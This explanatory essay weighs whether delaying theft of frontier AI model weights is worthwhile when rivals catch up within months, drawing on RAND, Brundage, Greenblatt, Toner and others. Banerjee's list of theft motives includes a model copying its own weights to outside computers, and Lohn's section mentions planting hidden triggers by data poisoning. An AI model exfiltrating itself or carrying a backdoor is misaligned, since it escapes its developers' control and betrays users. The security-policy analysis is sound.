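# Does Delaying the Theft of AI Model Weights Matter if Rivals Catch Up on Their Own?

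## Model weights, theft delay and the ways rivals catch up

An AI model's weights are the numbers that its training produces. They are stored in one large file, and anyone with that file and enough computer chips can run and alter the model. The strongest general models currently come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to their models but keep the weights to themselves. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want those weights. No company can yet count on holding off a determined major state, so much of the work of protecting weights amounts to theft delay, meaning security that postpones theft but is not expected to prevent it permanently.

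The value of delaying theft depends on what rivals achieve in the meantime. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba train their own strong models and release them some months after the leading American companies release theirs. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. If such developers will soon reach the leader's level anyway, delaying theft may achieve little.

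Suppose a developer finishes a new model today, and a rival could steal the weights in month two. On its own, the rival would match the model in month six, so the theft gives it that level of ability four months early. If better security delays the theft until month five, the rival gains only one month. After month six, the theft is worth very little because the rival already has a model as good. Thieves also need time to get a stolen model running and adapt it to their purposes. If that takes one month, the original four-month advantage shrinks to three.

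The six months in this example are the lag, the time between a leading model and the first rival model of equal measured ability. Independent replication means reaching that level through one's own training and research, without the leading model's weights. The sceptics' case against delaying theft depends on the lag being short and the replication being truly independent.

### How developers make a frontier model

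A frontier model is one whose general ability is at or near the highest of any model at the time. Today's frontier models are mostly large language models. A large language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights in a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the results are good. Running the finished model to get answers or work from it is called inference.

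Pretraining is the first stage of training and has usually been the largest. The developer feeds the model trillions of words, mostly from the internet, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights so that the model would have predicted the text slightly better. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, quotes estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, and the largest training runs have grown since.

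Post-training turns a pretrained model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that carries out tasks. Developers train the model on examples and ratings from people. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training once cost a small fraction of what pretraining did, but large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires well-made practice problems as well as chips, has made it much more expensive.

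Both stages depend on experiments. Researchers train many smaller models to find out which designs, data mixtures and settings work, and much of this work yields nothing useful. The cost of these experiments is easy to overlook because a quoted training cost normally covers only the final run. Brundage makes this point in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* about the popular belief that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's reasoning model o1 for a few million dollars, arguing that the total cost was far higher than the cost of training. Besides the model, the experiments produce unpublished know-how about designing and training models, which people in the field call algorithmic secrets.

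The finished weights are the product of all this spending, and using them is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference on a model of GPT-4's class cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. This is partly why RAND focused on weights. Recreating a model requires the chips, the data and the know-how, whereas a thief with the weights needs only the chips for inference and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

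### Four routes to the same ability

A rival can approach the ability of a leading model by doing its own research, using ideas the leader has published or let slip, distilling the leader's model, or stealing its weights. It may combine these methods, which affects how much delaying theft matters, because blocking one method may leave the others open.

A rival that does its own research has to pay for all the compute (the computing power of AI chips) it uses for experiments, the final training run and inference, as well as for data and capable staff. It ends up with both a model and a team that knows why the model works and can build the next one. This takes time, because the rival has to go through its own failed experiments, and a shortage of chips makes them take longer. The rival's model may also perform as well overall as the one it is trying to match, but it won't be identical. Two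 models with the same scores on general tests can differ a good deal in a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, and a state may care more about that skill than about the average.

Ideas are much easier to obtain. Companies publish some of their methods, and researchers take others with them when they change employers. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and human expertise rather than stored as a single digital object, and that a short conversation can pass some of it on. A good idea lets a rival get more from the chips it already owns. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that American companies' algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or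 more times larger. That figure is a projection from past efficiency gains, not a measurement. A rival that has the ideas must still collect data and train a model, and Brundage points out that such secrets have value only when applied on computing hardware.

Leaked ideas also make it harder to say whether a rival caught up independently. A laboratory that trains its own model from a competitor's recipe has not stolen any weights, but it would have taken longer without the recipe. If companies guarded their ideas better, rivals would take longer to replicate their models, and stealing the weights would be more useful to them.

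Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rival buys or otherwise obtains ordinary access to the leader's model, sends it many questions and tasks, and uses the answers as training data. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model normally breaks the terms of use. The NSA, CISA and FBI stated in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers the cost of training a frontier model, and called it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee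 on the Judiciary* (2026).

However much distillation helps rivals catch up, it has limits that theft lacks. Toner explains that it can only speed up or replace certain phases of a larger training process, and that nobody can take a whole model this way. The rival needs a capable model of its own to train on the answers of the leader's model, and the leader must be selling access. Outsiders cannot learn from a model that a company uses only internally, so distillation cannot begin until release, whereas a thief could take the weights on the day training ends.

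A rival that steals the weights immediately has the leader's complete model, without needing what Toner describes as a world-class team, months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. No company monitors how the stolen copy is used or blocks the rival's requests. The rival can train the model further, remove its safeguards, or use it to train other models through distillation, with no limit on the number of queries.

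Stolen weights come without the training data, a record of the experiments or the chips needed to run the model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. The thief also gets only the model that existed at the time of the theft. When the developer trains a better one, the thief must steal again or be able to build on what it has. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe behind them, but he expected that to change once models could do the work of AI researchers.

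### Security levels and the aim of delay

RAND's report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, introduced the scale the field commonly uses for the protection of weights. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of attacker. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs. SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort, and SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, which the top states can carry out more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and RAND describes it more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them.

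RAND stated in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that some of the necessary work could take years. The experts disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5, and the first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026.

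Until such protection exists, companies can realistically only delay the strongest attackers, who need to succeed just once. RAND estimates what attackers can do in a single operation, and warns that their overall chance of success rises when many attempts are likely. Security against a persistent state therefore depends on the odds of theft over time. Suppose spies have a one-in-five chance of obtaining the weights in any given month. On average they will need five months, and the chance that they succeed within six is about 74 per cent. If better security cuts the monthly chance to one in twenty, the average wait grows to twenty months and the six-month chance falls to about 26 per cent. These figures are invented, and real odds would shift from month to month, but they illustrate how security that is sure to fail eventually can still protect a model for most of the time in which it is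 ahead.

Strict security slows research, because fewer people are allowed to handle the weights and colleagues can share less of what they know. Brundage observes that no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company that accepts a large slowdown alone could lose its place. Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's estimate that, even after a crash effort by private companies, China would probably still get the weights if it made them its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the odds below 10%. Aschenbrenner took some comfort from his belief that China was not yet trying that hard, and he thought companies needed to improve their defences faster than the espionage intensified.

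Brundage is more hopeful about protecting weights than about protecting ideas. The weights take up terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, since staff and customers can use a model without it. Brundage's goal is to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. A rival's own progress makes this goal easier to reach, because as replication gets cheaper, less security is needed to make theft not worthwhile. But that progress also reduces what the defender gains by preventing theft.

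### Known thefts and leaks

As of early December 2026, no state or competitor is publicly known to have stolen a leading closed model's weights. But weights have leaked. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time got out irreversibly. It cited press coverage of a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and of a model by the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had already been giving its model's weights to approved researchers, so that leak is little guide to how well closely guarded weights would fare. The known thefts that Toner listed for the Senate in April 2026 included research secrets, chip information and training data, but no weights.

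Two security incidents in the autumn of 2026 raised the question again. A security start-up, Cathedral, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights or source code, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). In the same month, the authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. Officials described this as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device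 in executive meeting room* (2026).

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years. A company that finds one may also keep quiet, and Brundage notes that it might then face no consequences for the loss.

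## The case that rivals' own progress makes theft delay pointless

In its strongest form, the sceptics' argument has five steps:

1. Rivals match each leading model within months.
2. They do so by their own work, so they would catch up even if nobody ever stole any weights.
3. A stolen copy therefore saves a rival only those months.
4. Security strong enough to hold off a major state costs a great deal of money and slows research.
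5. Theft delay is therefore a poor purchase, and the money and effort would do more good elsewhere.

Good evidence supports the first premise, at least on general tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the closed models whose scores it had reached. For the second premise, sceptics can point out that the main training methods are public, and that once one company has shown a new skill is possible, the others know where to focus.

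Brundage, who rejects the conclusion, makes a strong case for premise 4. Heavy security slows a company down and could annoy its researchers so much that they leave for a competitor. American companies also cannot require everyone to hold a government clearance, because many of the researchers they depend on are not citizens. Brundage thinks some extreme measures could destroy the lead they were supposed to protect. Closing the current gaps in weight security would also take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

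The last step in the argument is that concentrating on keeping highly capable models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from repairing the systems that attackers exploit. The Stimson Center gave this warning in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), after Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the general public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding flaws in software.

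The full argument is easier to find as an objection someone answers than as a position someone defends. Brundage half-jokingly uses the label "security doomer" for people who believe that no one can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage calls this view reasonable but argues against it, and also answers the objections that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's o1 cheaply and that rivals can distill a model without stealing it, without naming anyone who holds either one. People who defend similar views in print make narrower claims about the price of stolen weights, the futility of secrecy, or the choice between delaying rivals and outcompeting them.

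### Stolen weights may fetch a low price

Banerjee describes *Why Steal Model Weights?* as hastily written, dictated in seven minutes and polished for an hour. The post considers seven possible motives for theft and quickly dismisses two: selling public access to the model and learning how the developer does its research. The second motive could still apply if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, because a thief could then get secrets by asking the model.

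The other five motives are more serious. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development, sell it to another state, or use it before its developer releases it. Activists could publish the weights out of conviction. The model might even copy its own weights to computers its developer does not control.

Rivals' progress could weaken the motive to steal weights in order to sell them. Banerjee guesses that another government might pay more than $100 million for a leading model, but doubts that the weights are worth much to a buyer if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Few buyers will pay that much when they can download a near equivalent for free. The same reasoning weakens the misuse motive. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a state that wants a model without safeguards gains from theft only if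 the closed model is better at the task.

Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models that speed up AI research. If a company had a model that made its researchers five times as productive, a thief could run it to speed up its own work, and a lagging country might overtake the leader. Without such a speed-up, Banerjee suspects that even an unreleased model may not be worth stealing, partly because companies would tighten security afterwards and the thief might get only one chance. A thief who reasoned this way would wait for the model that mattered most, so the low price of weights today would be a poor guide to what states will do later.

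### Secrecy over software may always fail

The security engineer Alec Muffett made a far more sweeping argument in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, written in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. He argued that protecting frontier models would become less important as they grew more capable, whereas RAND had written that it would become more important. He thought RAND's recommendations suited a company's personnel database but were "utterly useless in the real world" for something as big as frontier weights. As precedents, he cited the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films.

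Muffett thinks Unix is the most comparable case. AT&T owned it, and universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under severe legal restrictions. Most people ignored the restrictions, and copies circulated from about 1975 until about 1995, when Linux, whose source code anyone could read and change, became a credible replacement. The proprietary versions of Unix could not compete and survived mainly in niches. Muffett concludes that companies win by giving their product away as widely as possible and innovating faster than everyone else, and that those relying on politicians and lawyers to protect their lead will lose it.

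Muffett's history treats two processes as one. People leaked the Unix code, and later other people wrote a substitute that made it unnecessary. Only the substitute resembles a rival catching up by its own work, and by Muffett's dates it took about twenty years to arrive. The leaks show that the code was hard to keep secret, but not that secrecy was pointless, and the people who hoarded printouts evidently thought the code was valuable.

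Muffett's precedents also involve things that the owner had to hand over or could not contain. Universities received the Unix code and music buyers received the recording, whereas a company can sell the use of a model and keep the file. With cryptography, the American government was trying to restrict knowledge so compact that protesters printed source code on T-shirts. Cryptography also provides a counterexample, since Brundage points out that organisations routinely keep private keys worth billions of dollars from being stolen while much of the world relies on them. Muffett has good reasons to expect leaks, but his three cases don't show that weights must leak too.

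Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a related argument in a 2024 letter that TIME covered. He wrote that closing off models would not work because most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop China from stealing the weights. He expected that if models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would end up with the leading ones. This supports openness, but it is hard to reconcile with the sceptics' argument, because if adversaries gain an important advantage by stealing weights, their own research cannot be a full substitute.

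The security technologist Bruce Schneier made the boldest statement of this case after July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with scores close to those of the best American models. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he wrote that any American lead was now only a few months and that all attempts at control were futile. His examples were limits on who may use a model, export controls, blocked queries, kill switches and pauses in research. He did not mention securing weights, and some of his reasons do not apply to it. He objects that most controls apply only nationally and don't affect models that people run on their own machines, but a company that guards a file in its own data centre is protected against thieves from every country.

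Schneier's claim about the size of the lead does still apply, and he has another argument for it. A model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tasks and tools and controls what it may do. Schneier says that smaller open models with sophisticated harnesses can equal frontier models, and that the Czech company Aisle used this approach to reproduce Mythos's results in finding software flaws. If so, a rival can match a frontier model's skill at a task before it has an equally good model. But a thief could put an equally good harness around the stolen weights, so the rival's harness narrows the gap only while the leader's own harness is worse.

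Others who welcomed Kimi K3 rated it lower. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six months. mtslive's newsletter essay *Moonshot's Red Queen* judged it weaker than the leading American models on tasks that need more logical reasoning, but advised companies to plan as though each new capability would be public within two months. On that assumption, withholding a capability from defenders may be riskier than releasing it.

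### Outcompeting rivals instead of delaying them

In an August 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Elly Rostoum argues that the United States should invest aggressively in talent, compute and infrastructure to outcompete Beijing instead of "merely delaying it." Rostoum expects China to have advanced AI sooner or later, so the article also calls for the two countries to agree on testing standards, crisis hotlines and limits on catastrophic capabilities. It treats Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that Chinese researchers are talented, whatever part distillation played.

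Rostoum criticises restrictions on chip sales and a reported White House proposal to ban Chinese open-weight models. The article never mentions the theft of weights, and it does not dismiss the value of a lead. Rostoum estimates that chip restrictions give American companies a handful of extra years, far more than the few months in premise 1, and says that whoever has the most compute will very likely win. Zuckerberg made a similar criticism that month, when Meta released new open-weight models, complaining that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

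Turning this into an argument against protecting weights takes an extra step, and that step is doubtful. A country that spends heavily on better models gives thieves more to steal. If a rival can copy each model as it appears, it gets the results of that spending without paying for them and becomes harder to outbuild. Security and model development may draw on the same budget, but a company needs security more as its models pull ahead of its rivals'.

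Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the most careful argument of this kind in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They examine nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable, they argue, because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, its core techniques are well known, and adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. If nonproliferation delays the spread by a few months at most, they argue, governments should urgently invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, they want AI tools used to test the defences of hospitals and power grids, and better screening of synthetic biology orders.

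Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's case concerns the burden of government control. To keep capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps supervise what researchers may publish. A company guarding its own weights imposes none of this on anyone else, so much of their objection does not apply to preventing theft. They also accept that giving defenders more time to prepare can be useful. Toner shares their doubts about nonproliferation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, but calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can build defences. On this view, a society that is investing in resilience has reason to want the extra months.

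### Which premise carries the weight

Even if rivals match every model within months on their own, delaying theft is still worthwhile unless the months a thief would save are worth less than the security costs. Sceptics seldom defend the claim that they are worth less, though their argument mostly depends on it. Mowshowitz grants that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier open models were, but adds that "the months are denser now". If each month brings more progress than it used to, a shorter lag can still be a large gap. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives a much higher estimate of the loss, that adversaries who stole weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. That is hard to believe for general ability, given the lags that Raschka and Mowshowitz report.

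The word "only" in premise 3 also depends on when the count starts, because a thief can take a model before its developer announces it. By mtslive's account, Anthropic finished pretraining Mythos in February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, and Kimi K3 followed three months and ten days later. Counting from the end of pretraining, the gap was about five months, and mtslive did not consider Kimi K3 a full match for the American frontier.

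Premise 2, that rivals progress independently, matters less than it seems to, at least for now. If rivals keep up by distilling American models, a stolen copy saves them only a few months, as long as they can go on distilling. Independence becomes important when a company blocks distillation or keeps its best model for internal use, because rivals who depended on its outputs would then fall further behind and gain more from stealing the weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, believes that ending distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress without stopping it, so he accepts much of what the sceptics say about Chinese ability. He still wants American companies to secure their models' outputs like strategic assets, because he sees value in slowing a rival.

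The fourth premise, that security is a heavy burden, applies mainly to the most demanding measures. Brundage says most individual measures come nowhere near halving research speed, and that the serious disruption would come from adopting everything at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise mentions improvements that companies could make relatively quickly with coordinated effort. So if the first three premises hold and the fourth holds only for the strictest measures, it makes sense to skip those measures for models that rivals will soon match and still adopt the less disruptive ones.

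Finally, the argument holds only if whoever catches up publishes their model's weights. Russia or a criminal group cannot train a frontier model, so Moonshot's progress makes theft redundant for them only because Moonshot releases its weights. If the Chinese companies stopped doing that, every other thief would have as much reason to steal a leading American model as before those companies caught up.

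## The case that delaying theft still matters

People who defend theft delay rarely deny that rivals catch up. Miles Brundage, one of its main defenders, spent six years at OpenAI running its policy research and AGI preparedness teams, according to Jordan Schneider's interview *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields.) In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Brundage recalls that whenever OpenAI improved its results by training at a larger scale, other companies matched them within a few years at most, and typically within months. Latecomers usually paid much less because they could build on methods that scientists had published. He concludes that there is no secret ingredient the United States can protect forever, and that it will not have a monopoly on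 superhuman AI.

Brundage still wants governments and companies to invest heavily in protecting weights, and his essay on "security doomers" explains why.

### Some weights will stay worth protecting

Brundage accepts, for the sake of argument, that DeepSeek matched o1 for a few million dollars. He points to GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025. It certainly cost much more, and he expected it to be far more capable than DeepSeek's models once OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to it at scale. Brundage argues that by the time DeepSeek spends hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on a single training run, American companies will be further ahead, provided their government keeps its export controls on chips.

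So far the gap has not visibly widened. R1 appeared a few months after o1, and Raschka and Mowshowitz estimated that Chinese models in 2026 were also a few months behind. Brundage's forecast may still prove right for much larger models, but the record since he made it doesn't clearly support it.

He also expected training runs to soon cost more than the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars. If so, even a very elaborate theft would be cheaper than training the model. But by his own account, a latecomer can usually reproduce a model for much less than the leader paid, and a thief saves only that smaller amount.

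Another part of Brundage's argument would hold even if every rival caught up within weeks. He separates whether a particular model is worth protecting from whether anyone should build the technology to protect models. Some weights will always need it, he says, because they cost billions, were trained on very sensitive data, or do very sensitive work. A rival that matches a model's test scores has not obtained the private records in that model's training data. But this argument covers few models, and a sceptic could accept it and still doubt that companies should slow their work to guard an ordinary commercial model.

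Distillation raises a different objection, since a rival can learn from a model without access to its weights. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, and that adversarial distillation circumvents those defences. Brundage answers that people sometimes overstate what distillation achieves. Even if DeepSeek had partly distilled R1 from o1, which he had not seen anyone prove, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expects that an attacker will sometimes need the actual weights, for example when the quality of the underlying pretrained model matters a lot. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a panellist from one of the American companies likewise said that a rival relying on distillation stays behind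 the frontier.

Brundage would protect weights before ideas. In his sketch of success, weights leave a data centre only if several people approve. Equipment at both ends of each cable lets through only certain kinds of data, guards watch anyone who goes near the chips, and well-funded teams keep testing these defences by attacking them. Much of this did not exist when he wrote in 2025. For example, confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip during processing, could not yet handle production-size weights. He admits the task is far from trivial, but he thinks companies can achieve it for the most capable models and has seen no argument that it is impossible.

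Aschenbrenner set the opposite priority in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), arguing that algorithmic secrets needed the strictest protection years before weights did because researchers were already making the key discoveries. Brundage suspects that protecting most of these secrets would cost too much, and he is reassured that they are useful only on computing hardware. His plan therefore depends on rivals being short of chips. If a rival has plenty of chips and all the leaked ideas, it can soon train an equivalent model, so guarding the weights protects a shorter lead.

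### If thieves would have closed the gap anyway

In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that R1 gave him little reason to change his forecast. He already expected the United States and China to be roughly level if AI powerful enough to transform the world came soon, while many observers took R1's release as a sign that China would be close behind at that point. Greenblatt expected American companies to have inadequate security and thought China would probably steal both their models and their algorithmic secrets. He thought the United States would do the same to DeepSeek if DeepSeek took the lead and stopped publishing its weights. He expected the remaining differences to come mostly from compute and from how well each side used its AI.

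He thinks that when AI can speed up the labour of AI research tenfold, companies will be at SL3 or lower, so any state that wants the model can easily take it. Some states may not yet have realised how much such a model matters. By the time AI outperforms the best human experts, he expects security to have reached SL4 at most, and he thinks someone will probably steal that model too. He expects defences to hold only for models far beyond human ability, partly because AI systems will by then be helping to build those defences, although thieves may also be trying harder than ever.

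Greenblatt agrees with the sceptics that the gap will be small, but he thinks theft will close it before research does. If he is right, a Chinese company's progress hardly changes the outcome, because China would have had the model anyway. But if a company could keep thieves out, its remaining lead would depend on the rival's own research, and DeepSeek's success would be bad news for the defender. His argument explains why R1 did not change his forecast, but it doesn't show how much a delay is worth.

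Greenblatt concedes that a competitive Chinese industry makes security look less appealing, and especially less politically viable. He adds that it also suggests China would need less adaptation time, the months a thief needs to put stolen weights to full use. A shorter lag leaves the thief fewer months to gain, but a thief with skilled engineers loses fewer of them to adaptation, so cutting a month from both the lag and the adaptation time leaves the thief's gain unchanged. Greenblatt still considers marginal improvements in security important, and wants a high level of security before anyone builds superintelligence.

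This case depends on security staying weak, and outsiders can only estimate how weak it is. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. *Implications of the AI security gap* also estimates that companies are at least several years away from even a reduced version of RAND's SL5 measures. Greenblatt's forecast also assumes that transformative AI arrives soon. If it arrives later, companies will have time to strengthen their defences, and rivals' own research will matter more.

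Greenblatt's later work with Thomas Larsen depends more explicitly on how independent Chinese progress is. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises their draft roadmap for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. They consider a world where American companies coordinate well but guard their weights and algorithms badly, and China advances mostly through what leaks. In that world, they write, slowing down early to work on safety is "basically free", because China would slow down too. The American companies might move at whatever speed China would reach by default.

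Security is more valuable if China's progress came mostly from leaks, because stopping them would greatly lengthen the American lead. If China's progress came mostly from its own research, security could add only a little to that lead, and an American slowdown would use it up.

### Priorities and motives

Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the Senate that people in the field broadly consider weights the most important intellectual property for a frontier company to protect. She also concedes that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that their advances rest solely on theft. These positions are compatible because she never promises that security will stop China. Security would deny a thief a finished model but leave China's own research untouched.

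Toner mostly recommends measures that would slow research very little, so they largely avoid the sceptics' complaint about the burden of security. She wants the government to share intelligence about threats with AI companies and to assure them that antitrust law allows them to cooperate on defence. She also wants legal obstacles to vetting staff removed, so long as companies vet carefully and do not drive away the foreign researchers they depend on. But she asks Congress to treat security as just as central to American competitiveness as rapid innovation, arguing that the country cannot lead if its adversaries can easily get its best technology. That argument holds only if the best American models are well ahead of what China can build or distill, and if American leadership is worth pursuing. Muffett and Zuckerberg, who favour openness, would question both assumptions.

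Toner's colleague Andrew Lohn, who leads a small research team, conceded more to the sceptics about China's motives. He writes in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that until recently China had limited reasons to steal AI. American companies were trying to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, while Chinese companies were trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that were good enough. A company trying to reach the most users gains little from a copy of the best model. Beijing also blocks American AI services. By April 2026 China had bought none of the American chips that Washington had cleared for export, although smugglers had brought in billions of dollars' worth.

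Distrust was another reason. Lohn thinks Chinese leaders may fear that an American model carries its designers' worldview or a hidden trigger. He cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in a model, and leaked Anthropic code that included a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. The same fear could deter China from using a stolen model, since a thief couldn't easily find such a trigger.

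Lohn believes the motives for theft are growing because the best models now give a tactical advantage, above all in cybersecurity. In 2025, the company XBow topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, ahead of every human. Anthropic's Mythos then caused a stir among security specialists, and because Anthropic was withholding the model, China could learn its capabilities only by stealing it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* had already called unreleased models the real risk. Lohn adds that AI companies are more tempting targets because they hold thousands of newly found software flaws that nobody has fixed.

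Lohn's argument depends on the leading models having cyberattack and defence abilities that Chinese models still lack. He estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind in general and probably not far behind at finding security flaws. If Schneier is right that smaller open models with good software around them can already match Mythos at finding flaws, theft would benefit China less than Lohn supposes. But even a small advantage may be worth stealing if it lets an attacker use a flaw before the defender repairs it.

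Lohn makes one argument that does not depend on the length of the lead. American taxpayers may be asked to give AI companies energy, water, financial guarantees and relief from regulation. He thinks Congress should first demand assurances that the companies can protect what they build, so that China does not benefit from the sacrifice.

### Facts in dispute

In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the biggest disagreement in AI security as one about how quickly China is catching up, since few people doubt that it is. The two sides also differ on several other questions of fact:

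1. How long is the lag? David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months in June 2026. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* has it falling from 12–14 months to two or three, and predicts that competitors "can and will replicate" even AGI. Others reply that good test scores do not prove China has the chips and infrastructure to compete at the frontier.

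2. How much of the progress is independent? The Stanford panellist thought the American lead might be about 18 months without distillation, though American companies have an interest in blaming it. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months fits a cycle of distilling and releasing better than it fits independent innovation. But rivals who read the leaders' publications and copy proven ideas could produce a steady lag too. Lohn told the commission, in the hearing transcript *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), that the United States does not have a good understanding of how much of China's position comes from copying and how much from its own ability.

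3. Will more expensive models be harder to copy? Brundage expects larger training runs to keep American companies ahead while the export controls last. Sceptics expect latecomers to keep finding cheaper ways to the same result.

4. Can companies keep weights safe for long enough to matter? Greenblatt expects thieves to get several important models first. Brundage thinks companies could secure the most capable ones if governments helped to pay for the technology.

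5. How much can a thief do with the weights? The answer depends on the thief's chips and on how quickly its engineers can adapt the model.

6. What can someone do with a few extra months? For a chatbot the answer may be very little, whereas a model that finds software flaws could do serious damage before defenders catch up.

7. Will AI that automates research keep the leader ahead? Brundage allows that automated engineers might let the United States build dramatically better models than China's. Greenblatt expects China to steal the models that would do the engineering.

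## When replication makes theft redundant, worked with numbers

Most of these disputes are about some number of months, and a small formula shows how the numbers combine for one theft of one model. The formula is an illustration with invented inputs, not a published model.

Let G be the rival's lag in months, counted from the day the developer finished the model. Let t be the number of months from that day until the theft, and let a be the adaptation time. The thief has the stolen model in full use in month t + a, and its head start, H, is the time left until month G, when it would have caught up anyway. H cannot fall below zero:

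H = max(0, G − t − a)

Security that delays the theft by d months shortens a head start of H months by d months, or eliminates it if H is less than d. The reduction is min(d, H) months.

If a rival is eight months behind, steals the weights one month after the developer finishes, and needs another month to adapt them, it catches up 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 months sooner than it would on its own. Delaying the theft by three months cuts that head start to three months. A six-month delay removes it, and a delay of a year would do no more. With no delay, the head start would be two months for a rival four months behind and sixteen months for one eighteen months behind.

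| Lag (G) | Head start with no delay | After a 3-month delay | After a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 months | 6 | 3 | 0 |
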